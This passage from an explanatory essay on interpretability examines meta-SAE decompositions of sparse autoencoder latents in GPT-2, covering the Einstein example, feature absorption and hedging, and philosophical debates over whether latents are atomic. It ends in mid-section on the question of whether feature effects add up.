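### The parts of Einstein

The standard example is a latent that is active on references to Albert Einstein. Bussmann and colleagues list six meta-latents for it. (They write "5" in the accompanying text, but their table and summary both have six.)

| Meta-latent | Strength | Strength squared |
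|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | 0.096 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | 0.036 |
| Total | | 0.37 |

The last column gives a rough estimate of how much of the latent these parts account for. The estimate assumes that the Einstein direction and the six meta-latent directions all have length 1, that the six are at right angles to one another, and that each strength is the length of the Einstein direction's projection onto that meta-latent. By Pythagoras's theorem, the six would then explain 37% of the squared length, which is the sum of the squared strengths. The reconstruction would have a cosine of about 0.61 with the original.

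The assumption of right angles is probably too strict, because directions for science, astronomy and electricity are likely to overlap, and overlapping parts reinforce one another in the sum. If the average cosine between pairs of the six directions were 0.1, and their strengths were chosen to fit best, the share explained would rise to about 55%, the same as the average for the whole dictionary. A fair estimate is therefore between a third and a little over half. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that the remainder could represent something unique to Einstein or could itself be decomposable.

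The list also doesn't quite fit Einstein, because its physics is about electricity and energy, while he worked mainly on relativity and quantum mechanics. Bussmann and colleagues attribute this to relativity and quantum mechanics being rarer concepts. This makes sense for a dictionary of 2,304 entries, where each entry has to be useful for many latents.

Other latents break down similarly. Bussmann and colleagues call the first three examples below "slightly cherry-picked" and describe the other two as randomly selected.

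| Latent | Meta-latents |
|---|---|
| Rugby | Sports activities; words starting with "R"; Ireland; sports leagues; activities or processes |
| The Android operating system | Mobile phones; operating systems; cities in California |
| Democratic principles and social equality | Conjunctions in phrases about emotions; cultural identity and politics; personal development; regulation and policy |
| "Parted", as in "parted ways" | Ending or stopping; phrases like "square off" and "iron out"; part, portion or piece; crossings and boundaries; collaborations |
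| "Sheet of", "wall of", "line of" | "Of" phrases for collections; physical attributes; "of" phrases for quantities; phrases with "of" and "with"; user prompts with "to" |

Some of the parts are topics and others are facts about spelling or grammar. The rugby latent contains a part for the letter R, and the "parted" latent combines the idea of ending, the word "part" and a pattern of verb followed by particle. The rugby latent's direction has to rebuild whatever the model represents when it reads the word, and that evidently includes the spelling, even though few people would call the letter R part of the concept of rugby.

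Some of the parts are unconvincing. Californian cities relate to Android only through the technology industry's location, and the four parts of the "democratic principles" latent are vague enough to fit many other latents. The strengths published for the last two rows are also unreliable, because the tables for "parted" and "sheet of" contain the same five numbers in the same order (0.35, 0.27, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.18). One of them almost certainly contains a copying error.

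The meta-latent that is active on the most latents has no clear meaning. It is active on 2% of them, or roughly 980, which is over eleven times as many as the average meta-latent. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that it may be an average direction for whatever the other meta-latents explain badly. If so, part of the 55% comes from an uninterpretable average direction.

### Testing the labels

People can connect almost any latent to a handful of vague labels, so Leask and colleagues tested the labels on 1,000 randomly chosen latents. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, write all the explanations. For each latent in the original dictionary, they first showed the model text on which the latent was active to varying degrees and asked what the latent responds to. Then, for each meta-latent, they showed the model the explanations and some of the top examples for every latent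 on which the meta-latent was active, and asked what those latents had in common.

GPT-4o-mini was then given the explanations of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked to pick that latent's explanation from five options, the other four being explanations of random latents. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three percentage points. A model that identified two thirds of the latents and guessed on the rest would be expected to get about the same score.

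The meta-latents therefore carry information about the latents they rebuild, but it is hard to tell how much because the wrong answers were easy to rule out. Four random latents from a dictionary of 49,152 will mostly concern unrelated subjects, so a list that includes "science", "German" and "prominent figures" can identify Einstein without describing him well. A stricter test would use near neighbours as the wrong answers. For example, the same dictionary has a latent for Edison, another famous name that starts with E and is connected with electricity, and the meta-latents might not be enough to distinguish the two.

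The test also has a small leak, because the explanation of each meta-latent summarises all the latents on which it is active, including the one being tested. This should matter little for a meta-latent shared by 85 latents, but when only three or four share it, the explanation could contain much of the answer. Leaving the tested latent out when writing the explanation would fix this.

Researchers can avoid relying on labels by changing a meta-latent and observing the effect on the language model. Bussmann and colleagues tried this informally by editing what GPT-2 associates with Tokyo and Paris.

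### Are meta-latents just the latents of a small dictionary?

One would expect an ordinary small dictionary to contain the parts of the Einstein latent. To check this, Bussmann and colleagues listed the latents most similar to the Einstein latent in two ordinary SAEs, the 49,152-entry one it belongs to and one with 3,072 entries.

| Nearest in the 49,152 dictionary | Cosine | Nearest in the 3,072 dictionary | Cosine |
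|---|---|---|---|
| "Physics" | 0.50 | Economics, maths or physics | 0.39 |
| Famous scientists and philosophers | 0.49 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| "Astronomer" | 0.47 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| Edison | 0.47 | Germany or Germans | 0.31 |
| Famous writers and philosophers | 0.45 | Astronomical terms | 0.30 |
| "Scientist" | 0.43 | Wikileaks, Airbnb and other organisations | 0.29 |

Some of the neighbours in the large dictionary, such as Edison, are Einstein's peers rather than properties of him. The neighbours in the small dictionary are nearly the same as the meta-latents, including science, fame, Germany and astronomy, but are sometimes narrower. For example, the small dictionary's astronomy latent is mostly active on words for the Moon, the Earth, planets and asteroids, while the corresponding meta-latent also covers galaxies, black holes, astronauts and *Star Wars*.

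The Einstein latent may be one of the blends that the stitching rule wrongly classifies as novel. Its closest match in the 3,072-entry dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.39, below the 0.7 threshold, but that dictionary seems to contain many of its parts. Adding the Einstein latent could still lower the reconstruction error, because those parts miss half or more of its direction.

The resemblance between meta-latents and small-dictionary latents extends beyond the Einstein example. Many meta-latents have no close match (a cosine above 0.7) in the large dictionary the meta-SAE was trained on, but often have one in a 3,072-entry dictionary trained separately on GPT-2's activations. Meta-latents are also closer to perpendicular to one another than the large dictionary's latents are. Bussmann and colleagues attribute this to dictionary size, because the latents of the 3,072-entry dictionary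 are spread out to a similar degree.

They then tested whether latents from small dictionaries could replace the meta-latents. They swapped each meta-latent's direction for the most similar direction from four ordinary SAEs, with 768 to 6,144 entries, and compared how well the large dictionary's directions were reconstructed, using random directions as a baseline. In one version they left the meta-SAE's encoder unchanged, and in another they trained it for 5,000 more passes to suit its new directions. With the retrained encoder, the replacement directions did only slightly worse than the original meta-latents. Leask and colleagues repeat this finding in their paper and conclude that the latents of larger SAEs are composed of latents from smaller ones.

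Similar parts need not mean similar breakdowns, though. Bussmann and colleagues built two networks of connections among the 49,152 latents. In the first, two latents are connected if they share a meta-latent. In the second, they are connected if both have a cosine above some threshold with the same latent in the 3,072-entry dictionary. They set the threshold so that both networks had the same number of connections, and found that 28.92% of the connections were shared. (They write "vertices", but the calculation they describe counts connections.)

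That overlap is well above chance. If the networks were unrelated, the expected overlap would equal the fraction of all possible pairs that each network connects. Each latent has about four meta-latents, and no meta-latent is active on more than 2% of latents, so that fraction is at most 8%. It is closer to 1% if each meta-latent is active on a similar number of latents. Still, about seven connections in ten differ, and Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the meta-SAE finds substantially different relationships.

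Some of the difference probably arises because the second network uses one threshold to assign parts to every latent, while latents differ widely in how close they are to anything in the small dictionary. With a threshold of 0.4, "sheet of" would have at least three parts (its closest matches are at 0.62, 0.55 and 0.50) and Einstein would have none. The meta-SAE always looks for the combination that best rebuilds the direction, even if the individual matches are weak. Choosing small-dictionary latents in the same way would make the comparison fairer, and Bussmann and colleagues think it would plausibly give results similar to the meta-SAE's.

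A commenter on the post pointed out a systematic reason to expect the two kinds of dictionary to differ. An ordinary SAE learns from activations, so common concepts dominate its training. A meta-SAE learns from decoder directions, and each direction counts equally however rarely its latent is active. If one latent is active on 1% of tokens and another on 0.01%, the first supplies a hundred times as many activations to an ordinary SAE, but each supplies one training example to the meta-SAE. The meta-SAE should therefore describe rare concepts more finely and common ones more coarsely than an ordinary SAE of the same size. The commenter suggested sampling each direction in proportion to its latent's average activation, which would reduce the difference.

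One of the post's authors agreed that this was plausible, and added that a meta-SAE gains most from parts that help to rebuild many latents, so it should favour concepts that split a lot. The same author described the meta-SAE as one of several methods that would probably show that latents aren't atomic. Its practical advantages are that it takes much less compute to train than a small SAE, because the training set is tiny, and that BatchTopK makes it easy to control how many parts each latent has. Researchers who already have small dictionaries may not need it.

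If the meta-SAE's latents are close to those of an ordinary small dictionary, the experiment mostly shows that a large dictionary's latents can be partly rewritten in terms of a smaller one's. It gives no independent reason to think that the meta-latents are themselves basic, and Bussmann and colleagues don't claim that they are. They write that they wouldn't be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size. Whether such a rewriting proves that the larger dictionary's latents are not basic is a separate question.

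### How "talk" splits

Meta-latents can also describe what happens when a latent splits. Bussmann and colleagues trained a separate meta-SAE on all 195,840 decoder directions from the eight GPT-2 dictionaries, which range from 768 to 98,304 entries. This meta-SAE decomposes a latent and its finer versions using one shared set of meta-latents, which shows what each version adds. As in the stitching experiments, the researchers treated latents as related if their cosine similarity was above 0.7.

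The 24,576-entry dictionary has a latent for the word "talk", and a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking, is active on it. In the 49,152-entry dictionary, several latents replace it. Bussmann and colleagues count seven but list six. The talking meta-latent is active on all six, and five also have other active meta-latents.

| Latent in the 49,152 dictionary | Meta-latents besides "talking or speaking" |
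|---|---|
| "Talk" as a noun | Verbs used as nouns; "conversation", "discussion" and "interview" |
| "Talk" as the first word of a sentence | Verbs in the imperative |
| "Talk" in the future, as in "let's talk about" | "Let's" and "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "Talk" | None |
| "Talking" as an adjective, as in "talking point" | Verbs used as adjectives; profane or explicit language |
| "Talking" and "chatting" | "Conversation", "discussion" and "interview" |

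These finer latents are more like the original meaning plus a modifier than like subcategories, such as "algebra" and "geometry" under "math". Most of the modifiers have nothing to do with talking. "Verbs in the imperative" could apply equally to "look" or "wait", so if other verbs split in the same way, the larger dictionary would have latents for combinations of verbs and grammatical roles, much like those in the grid of colours and shapes. It isn't obvious why the latent for "talking point" includes "profane or explicit language".

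The pattern of one part before the split and several after it comes partly from the training data. A direction found in all eight dictionaries appears eight times in this meta-SAE's training set, while a direction found only in the largest appears once. Training therefore favors a dedicated meta-latent for any direction that recurs across dictionary sizes, and those are mostly the broad ones. Bussmann and colleagues suspect that this is largely why the "talk" latent in the smaller dictionary has only one part. They also found that latents in smaller dictionaries have fewer meta-latents on average, and the repetition would contribute to this even if those latents were no simpler than the rest.

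The repetition doesn't affect the Einstein, rugby and Android breakdowns, because that meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152-entry dictionary alone. Removing near-duplicate directions from the eight dictionaries before training would show how much of the "talk" pattern remains.

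## Why does training for sparsity produce compound latents?

Neither term of an SAE's training loss directly rewards latents that match the model's own features, so a dictionary of compounds can have a lower loss than a dictionary of features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with the three colours and three shapes.

### The cost of a blue square

Suppose that each input's activation is the sum of a colour direction $\mathbf{c}$ and a shape direction $\mathbf{s}$, both of length 1 and at right angles as before. A dictionary of the six separate directions rebuilds a blue square from two latents, each with value 1. The dictionary of nine compounds needs only one, with value $\sqrt{2}$:

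$$\mathbf{x} = 1\cdot\mathbf{c} + 1\cdot\mathbf{s} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{s}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| | Six separate latents | Nine compound latents |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term, which is 29% lower for the compounds. The TopK rule has no penalty but also favours compounds. If it allows one active latent per input, the six-latent dictionary can rebuild only the colour or only the shape, which leaves a squared error of 1.

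Reconstruction is equally good only because colour and shape have the same strength. If the model represents "blue" with strength $a$ and "square" with strength $b$, the compound latent alone leaves an error of at least $(a-b)^2/2$. Compounds therefore work best for features whose strengths rise and fall together.

### Why larger dictionaries have more compounds

The number of separate latents needed is the sum of the number of values each property can take, while the number of compounds is the product. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 compounds, and a third property with ten values raises those numbers to 30 and 1,000, so a small dictionary has no room for all the compounds.

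A dictionary can also contain some compounds but not all of them. If blue squares make up 30% of inputs, adding a "blue square" latent to the six separate ones lowers L0 from 2 to 1.7. If they make up 1%, L0 falls only to 1.99. The most common combinations are therefore the first to be worth a latent.

A spare latent could instead represent a feature that the dictionary lacks. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, and ignoring shrinkage, a compound latent lowers the loss by $0.1 \times (2 - \sqrt{2})$, or about 0.06, each time its combination occurs. A latent for a missing feature of strength 1 removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1, so it lowers the loss by 0.9 each time the feature occurs. The compound is the better use of the latent only if the combination is more than about 15 times as common as the missing feature. Feature frequencies differ by far more than a factor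 of 15, so a dictionary can start to form compounds of common features long before it covers the rare ones. This fits the stitching results, in which the larger dictionary had both novel latents and rearranged versions of old ones.

### Compounds that the model itself might make

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, predicted that compounds would proliferate for a different reason. A sum of feature vectors shows which features are present but not how they are related, so a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck would have the same representation. A network that needs to tell them apart must combine the vectors in some other way.

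One candidate binding operation takes the outer product of two vectors, multiplying every number in one by every number in the other, and compresses the result back to the original length. If each vector draws on $m$ features, the bound vector draws on up to $m^2$ pair directions, so 1,000 features could give a million pairs. The dictionary would then contain many versions of one concept in different contexts. It might miss rare pairs, because an SAE would need far more data to find them. Wattenberg and Viégas's example is "inspiring architecture". They also note that Bricken and colleagues found one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general.

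Leask and colleagues cite this paper as predicting that the sparsity penalty causes composition, but its argument doesn't depend on the penalty, because the pairs would exist in the model before anyone trained an SAE on it.

Outer-product binding would also produce a different geometry. In the colour-and-shape dictionary, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain "blue". If "square" and "circle" are at right angles, their outer products with "blue" are too, and a random compression would roughly preserve this. A meta-SAE would then find little in common between the two latents. The meta-SAE's partial success on GPT-2 suggests that many latents in the GPT-2 dictionary are sums instead. Wattenberg and Viégas call their own arguments conjectural and note that the evidence for outer-product binding in real networks is mixed.

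### Testing composition where the true features are known

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAEs learn compounds. The inputs had four features, $x_1$, $x_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$, with one $x$ and one $y$ active at a time, like a colour and a shape. A tiny network learned to compress these inputs into two numbers and rebuild them. It represented $x_1$ and $x_2$ as opposite directions along one axis, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ as opposite directions along the other. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the pairs of numbers to see whether they would find these four directions or the four diagonals between them, each standing for one combination of an $x$ and a $y$.

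In one version of the experiment, the two active features always had equal strength, and the SAEs mostly learned the diagonals. Of five SAEs trained with the same settings, only one found even a single true direction, and varying the learning rate and the penalty weight didn't reliably help. But this is weak evidence, because every activation in this version lies on a diagonal and nothing in the data singles out the original axes. Anders and colleagues write that the combinations are probably the more natural description of such data.

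In one version where the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more consistently. In another, where 75% of inputs had only one active feature, the SAEs found the true directions more often, but still not reliably.

Anders and colleagues blame the L1 penalty, and a short calculation shows how far it can account for these results. Assume that the network's two axes are at right angles and equally long. Both the four true directions and the four diagonals can then rebuild every activation exactly. An activation with strengths $a$ and $b$ has an L1 cost of $a + b$ with the true directions and $\sqrt{2}\,\max(a, b)$ with the diagonals. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average costs are:

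| Inputs | True directions | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, equal strength | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two features, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| One feature 75% of the time, otherwise two with independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The penalty is lower for the diagonals when two features are always active, but lower for the true directions when most inputs have one feature. SAEs that still learned combinations in the second case had probably settled on a worse solution during training. The penalty also doesn't explain why SAEs learned combinations more consistently when the features had independent strengths, since combinations then reduce the penalty by 6% instead of 29%.

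The toy model therefore shows that the L1 penalty can be lower for combinations than for the true features, but some of the SAE failures in it have another cause. The model is also very small, with as many combinations as features. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features when there are many of each kind, because each combination is then rare.

### Absorption: when one feature implies another

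The compounds for the nine coloured shapes needed three extra latents, but a compound needs none when one feature always occurs with another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. With separate latents for the two features, "short" has an L1 penalty of 2, as the blue square did. If the "short" latent's direction also includes "starts with S", the general latent can stay inactive on that word, and the penalty falls to 1.41. The penalty for other words starting with S doesn't change.

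Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They demonstrated it with four features at right angles and an SAE with four latents. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features activated independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features active only when the common one was. The common feature's latent stopped activating on inputs where both features were active, a fifth of the inputs it should respond to, and the rare feature's latent combined both directions.

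The same pattern appears in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. One latent appears to respond to words starting with S, but it is inactive on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. To check which latent carried the spelling information, the researchers removed latents' contributions while the model was naming the word's first letter. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they first took the "starts with S" component out of the "short" latent's direction.

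Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the general latent is still weakly active.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents has one for female words and names, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responds to "Lily", which has its own latent.

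Absorption may explain why the meta-SAE found "words starting with a capital E" in the Einstein latent and "words starting with R" in the rugby latent. Testing this would require checking whether a general letter latent fails to activate on "Einstein" and "rugby", which those breakdowns don't show.

### Hedging: how small dictionaries mix features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Feature Hedging* that small dictionaries mix features, as large ones do, but because of the reconstruction error instead of the sparsity penalty. When a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, training can lower the error by blending some of one feature into the latent for the other.

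Their simplest example is an SAE with a single latent and two features at right angles. A general feature is active on 25% of inputs, and a specific one is active on a fifth of those and never on its own. Ideally the latent would represent the general feature and ignore the specific one. But the error is lower if the latent's direction includes some of the specific feature. With the offsets at zero and no sparsity penalty, the best mixture has 0.24 parts of the specific feature to one part of the general one:

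| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, general feature only | Squared error, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feature alone | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Both features | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

Squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones, so the mixture is better overall even though it describes the more common inputs less accurately. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained learned almost the same proportions, about a quarter. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixed latent is active on the same inputs as a pure one.

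Latents can also mix features that don't form a hierarchy. When the second feature could occur alone but was more likely alongside the first, the latent mixed the two under a weak penalty but not under a strong one. When the second feature was less likely alongside the first, the latent included a negative amount of it, and a stronger penalty did not change this. SAEs with a latent for each feature learned the true features in both cases.

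To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent had blended in a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move as training removed that feature. They measured how far the old directions had shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. They argue that absorption can't produce this shift, because absorption changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

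Among dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was far greater in those with 4,096 or fewer, but it never reached zero, even in the largest. The measure itself may explain part of the decline, because adding 64 latents enlarges the smallest dictionary by half and the largest by only 0.1%. In a large dictionary, the new latents are therefore less likely to capture the features blended into a typical old latent. Adding the same percentage of latents to each dictionary would make the comparison across sizes fairer.

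Using a smaller dictionary to reduce absorption therefore risks more hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent some hedging but makes absorption worse. Some training methods try to balance the two.

The trade-off also affects how to read the meta-SAE results. Most of the small GPT-2 dictionaries whose latents could replace the meta-latents are in the size range where hedging was greatest in Gemma, though sizes may not be directly comparable between the two models. Parts of the Einstein latent such as "science and scientists" or "prominent figures" may therefore be mixtures of correlated features, even though they are broader than the Einstein latent.

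## Does a successful decomposition prove that a latent is not basic?

The case against atomic latents starts from a measurement of directions and ends with a claim about units. Leask and colleagues don't set it out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. A weighted sum of a few meta-latents comes fairly close to the decoder direction of a typical latent in the large dictionary.
2. Many of those meta-latents have clear meanings that fit the latent, as "science" and "German" fit Einstein.
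3. If a few meaningful directions add up to a unit's direction, the unit is not basic.
4. Therefore many latents in the large dictionary are not basic.

The 55% of variance explained and the 73% score on the labelling test are evidence about the first two statements. The third statement is a principle about what counts as a part, and it is an assumption of the experiments.

An analogy in the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the principle needs the word "meaningful". Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical and can be recombined into many different words. But the shared columns depend on the typeface and the cutting, and have nothing to do with what the words mean. Grindrod uses the analogy against the idea that SAE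 features must be components of a word's meaning because they add up to its activation. It applies equally to meta-latents that add up to a latent. He accepts that readable features are some evidence of real components, since strips of ink, unlike those features, have no meaning of their own. The argument from decomposition therefore depends heavily on the labels, and the test of those labels used wrong answers that were easy to rule out.

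### Would an ideal dictionary also break down?

A commenter on *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* suspected that one could train a smaller, somewhat lossy meta-SAE even on an idealized dictionary, by discarding rare properties whose loss would matter little. One of the post's authors replied that an idealized dictionary has no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to learn.

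A short calculation supports the reply when the ideal features are at right angles to one another. Let there be $N$ such directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of length 1, and a meta-SAE with $m$ entries. The entries span a space of at most $m$ dimensions. If $P$ is the projection onto that space, and the offset is zero, the share of the directions that the meta-SAE can explain is at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|P\,\mathbf{d}_i\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{m}{N}$$

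With 100 entries for 1,000 features, the limit is 10%. The commenter's lossy meta-SAE exists, but it is no better than memorising 100 features and ignoring the other 900.

The limit doesn't apply directly to GPT-2's 49,152 latents, because they can't all be at right angles in 768 dimensions. Random directions are the nearest equivalent, and by the rough estimates given earlier, a meta-SAE of the same size would explain about a tenth of their variance. Discarding rare properties therefore can't account for the 55% of variance explained for GPT-2's latents.

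The reply has its own weakness. It defines basic units as unrelated ones, so any shared structure automatically counts against a dictionary. The reply's author was unsure whether such units are possible or even desirable.

The days of the week show how units could be related without being built from one another. Leask and colleagues cite a finding that a group of GPT-2 latents reconstructs the names of the weekdays as points on a circle. Suppose that seven day directions are evenly spaced around a circle, and that three meta-latents lie in the same plane, 120 degrees apart, with the first pointing at Monday. Every day then lies on a meta-latent or between two, so one or two meta-latents can reconstruct it exactly. Tuesday, for example, is 1.07 times the first plus 0.90 times the second. The meta-latents would also look interpretable, because each is active on a run of neighbouring days and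 could be labelled "around Monday", "midweek" or "end of the week".

All the premises hold in this example, with no reconstruction error. But rotating the three meta-latents by any angle would give an equally good set, so it is hard to see why "midweek" should be more basic than "Tuesday". If the basic unit is instead the whole plane, then neither the day latents nor the meta-latents are basic.

### What remains of Einstein

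The meta-SAE leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained. For a typical latent, whose direction has length 1, the unexplained remainder has a length of $\sqrt{0.45}$, or about 0.67. The Einstein latent's remainder is estimated to have a length between 0.67 and 0.79. The strongest of the latent's six named parts, science and scientists, has a strength of 0.31, less than half the length of the remainder.

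If the remainder is a sum of rarer parts, such as relativity, a larger meta-SAE should find them, and the argument that the latent is not basic gets stronger. If it is a single direction specific to Einstein, the latent is still a compound, but one of its parts is as specific as the latent itself. If most latents had such a remainder, a full list of units would need about 49,000 remainders as well as the 2,304 shared parts, making it longer than the dictionary it was meant to simplify. In that case, the meta-latents could not replace the latents, even though the latents would not be basic.

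Grindrod discusses a version of this difficulty called the "residuum problem", which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in 1998 against the view that word meanings are built from simpler ones. If the meaning of "red" is "coloured" plus something else, the extra part must distinguish red from all other colours. But anything that does this already picks out only coloured things, so "coloured" seems to add nothing. Similarly, whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be enough to identify him without "science" or "German".

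Grindrod notes that the problem gets worse when parts come in degrees, because it is unclear what it would mean to halve the "royal" part of "king". He leaves the problem open. One can subtract or halve any vector, so for a network the question is whether it ever uses the result. One could check this by looking for text on which GPT-2's activations contain the Einstein remainder without most of the six parts, such as text about a dog named Einstein.

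### The parts depend on the set-up

A meta-SAE gives equal weight to rare and common latents. This is a fairly weak objection to the conclusion that latents have parts, because rare latents can be compounds too. The weighting matters more for which parts the meta-SAE finds and for what the 55% means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the latents account for half of all the activity in the dictionary, and that the meta-SAE explains none of their variance and 58% of the variance of the rest. The average over latents would still be 55%, but the average weighted by activity would be 29%. The real weighted figure would be easy to compute. The commenter who pointed out the equal weighting didn't think it obvious which weighting gives the more "fundamental" parts.

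Whether a latent looks basic depends on the width of the meta-SAE, which the researchers choose. A meta-SAE with 49,152 entries could give every latent its own entry, so every latent would look basic. With 2,304 entries, most latents look like compounds.

A good argument for the narrow version is that it gives a much shorter description. Writing out all 49,152 directions takes about 37.7 million numbers. The meta-latents, together with the position and strength of four of them for each latent, take about 2.2 million, or 17 times fewer. Unrelated directions could not be compressed this much with similar accuracy. But a short description can use convenient building blocks that the model never uses, so the saving is evidence of shared structure rather than of basic units.

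Repeating the procedure would not necessarily reach basic latents. Another commenter asked about a meta-meta-SAE and expected it to lose even more. If every level explained 55% of the variance in the level below, two levels would preserve about 30% of the original directions' variance and three about 17%. Keeping the same ratio of inputs to entries would also shrink the dictionary from 2,304 entries to 108 and then to 5, so the process would run out of entries whether or not it had reached basic latents. Bussmann and colleagues don't claim that it would reach them, and they warn that meta-SAEs may learn common combinations of combinations, just as SAEs learn common combinations of features.

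### Parts or relations?

Einstein was German, so a model that represents him well should relate him to Germany. That relation doesn't settle whether "German" is part of the model's representation of Einstein. Bussmann and colleagues borrow two accounts of concepts from a 1999 survey by Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis. On the containment model, a complex concept "literally has those other concepts as proper parts", as "bachelor" might contain "unmarried" and "man". On the inferential model, it "stands in a privileged relation to these other concepts", generally because someone who has the concept is disposed to draw certain inferences. Someone with the concept "Einstein" would then infer "German", though "Einstein" would not contain it.

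Bussmann and colleagues show some sympathy for the containment model when they call some latents more atomic than others, but they don't commit to either model. They suggest that if the inferential model is right, latents might be better pictured as nodes in a network of relations, which can contain loops, than as levels of a hierarchy.

The two accounts are harder to separate in a dictionary than in philosophy, because something the model infers from a concept can become part of that concept's latent. Suppose that GPT-2 has a basic Einstein feature, and that an early layer responds to it by adding the "German" direction to the residual stream. By layer 8 the two directions nearly always occur together. An SAE trained to use few latents would merge them, as it does with "short" and "starts with S". A meta-SAE would correctly find "German" in the Einstein latent, even though the model's Einstein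 feature has no parts. It is therefore easier to show that a latent is a compound than to show that the model has no basic unit for the same thing.

Grindrod's own view is close to the network picture. He defends a form of holism, the theory that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this theory because they place words with similar meanings close together. SAE features seemed to threaten it because they suggest that a model might build meanings from a stock of simple ones.

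To see whether latents could be building blocks, Grindrod examined those that Bricken and colleagues' dictionary uses for "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. Four contribute noticeably. One responds to "grow" and its other forms, and the others respond to "-ing" endings, first-person contexts and verbs for bodily actions. The "grow" latent supplies most of the meaning, much as the "talking or speaking" latent did for "talk". Grindrod also finds many latents too specific to be building blocks. He concludes that latents belong to the same web of similarities as words, not to a more basic level beneath it.

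Grindrod doesn't rely on the results of Leask and colleagues, which he calls "somewhat preliminary" because they concern only two SAEs. The stitching experiments in fact used ten SAEs. His caution is fairer for the Einstein decomposition, which comes from one meta-SAE trained on one dictionary.

### Editing Tokyo with pieces of Paris

Changing the parts and observing GPT-2's behaviour tests more directly whether the model uses them. Bussmann and colleagues did this with cities. In sentences about Tokyo, GPT-2 Small normally gives Japan, Japanese, Asia and the yen higher probability than their counterparts for Paris. Replacing the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent reversed all four rankings.

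The Tokyo latent has four meta-latents and the Paris latent has five, including a shared one for references to cities. The researchers then removed three of Tokyo's meta-latents (cities, names starting with T, and Japan) and added one of Paris's, for features of Romance languages. This changed only the predicted language and currency. Some of the unchanged predictions were weak, with Japan's lead over France falling from 5.8 to 1.0 in log probability.

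A sceptic could say that such edits only move Tokyo part of the way to Paris, so the least secure facts change first. We can check this roughly from the published figures by assuming that each preference shifts steadily as Tokyo's latent turns into Paris's, and computing the point at which it reverses. Searching all combinations of the meta-latents gave four different outcomes in which something changed.

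| Fact about Tokyo | Predicted point of reversal | Outcomes in which it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 38% of the way | 2 of 4 |
| Language | 62% | 3 of 4 |
| Continent | 65% | 1 of 4 |
| Currency | 81% | 4 of 4 |

The pieces seem to carry somewhat separate information. If the edits only moved Tokyo part of the way, the country should change most often and the currency least often, but the results were nearly the opposite.

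Adding the meta-latent labelled as words containing "-us" made GPT-2 give French answers for Tokyo's country, language and currency, though the label has no obvious connection to France. Bussmann and colleagues offer an explanation based on the endings of capital cities' names but call it unsatisfactory. They also picked the edits from up to 256 possible combinations and did not measure how much the edits damaged the rest of the model's behaviour. The experiment gives modest evidence that GPT-2 responds to the meta-latents separately, and less evidence that the labels describe what the meta-latents do.

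### Do the effects of features add up?

Even if the Einstein direction were exactly the sum of its parts, the effect of adding it to the model needn't be the sum of the parts' effects, because the later layers are nonlinear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how closely the combined effect of whole latents matches the sum of their separate effects.

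For each prompt they took the 16 most strongly active latents at one position in the text. They kept a random subset $S$ of those latents' contributions and removed the others, leaving everything else in the activation unchanged. The later layers then ran as usual, and the researchers recorded a score $g(S)$ for the model's behaviour, usually its preference for the right next word over a wrong one. They fitted an additive formula to the scores, with one number $\theta_i$ per latent, and measured the share of the variance it missed:

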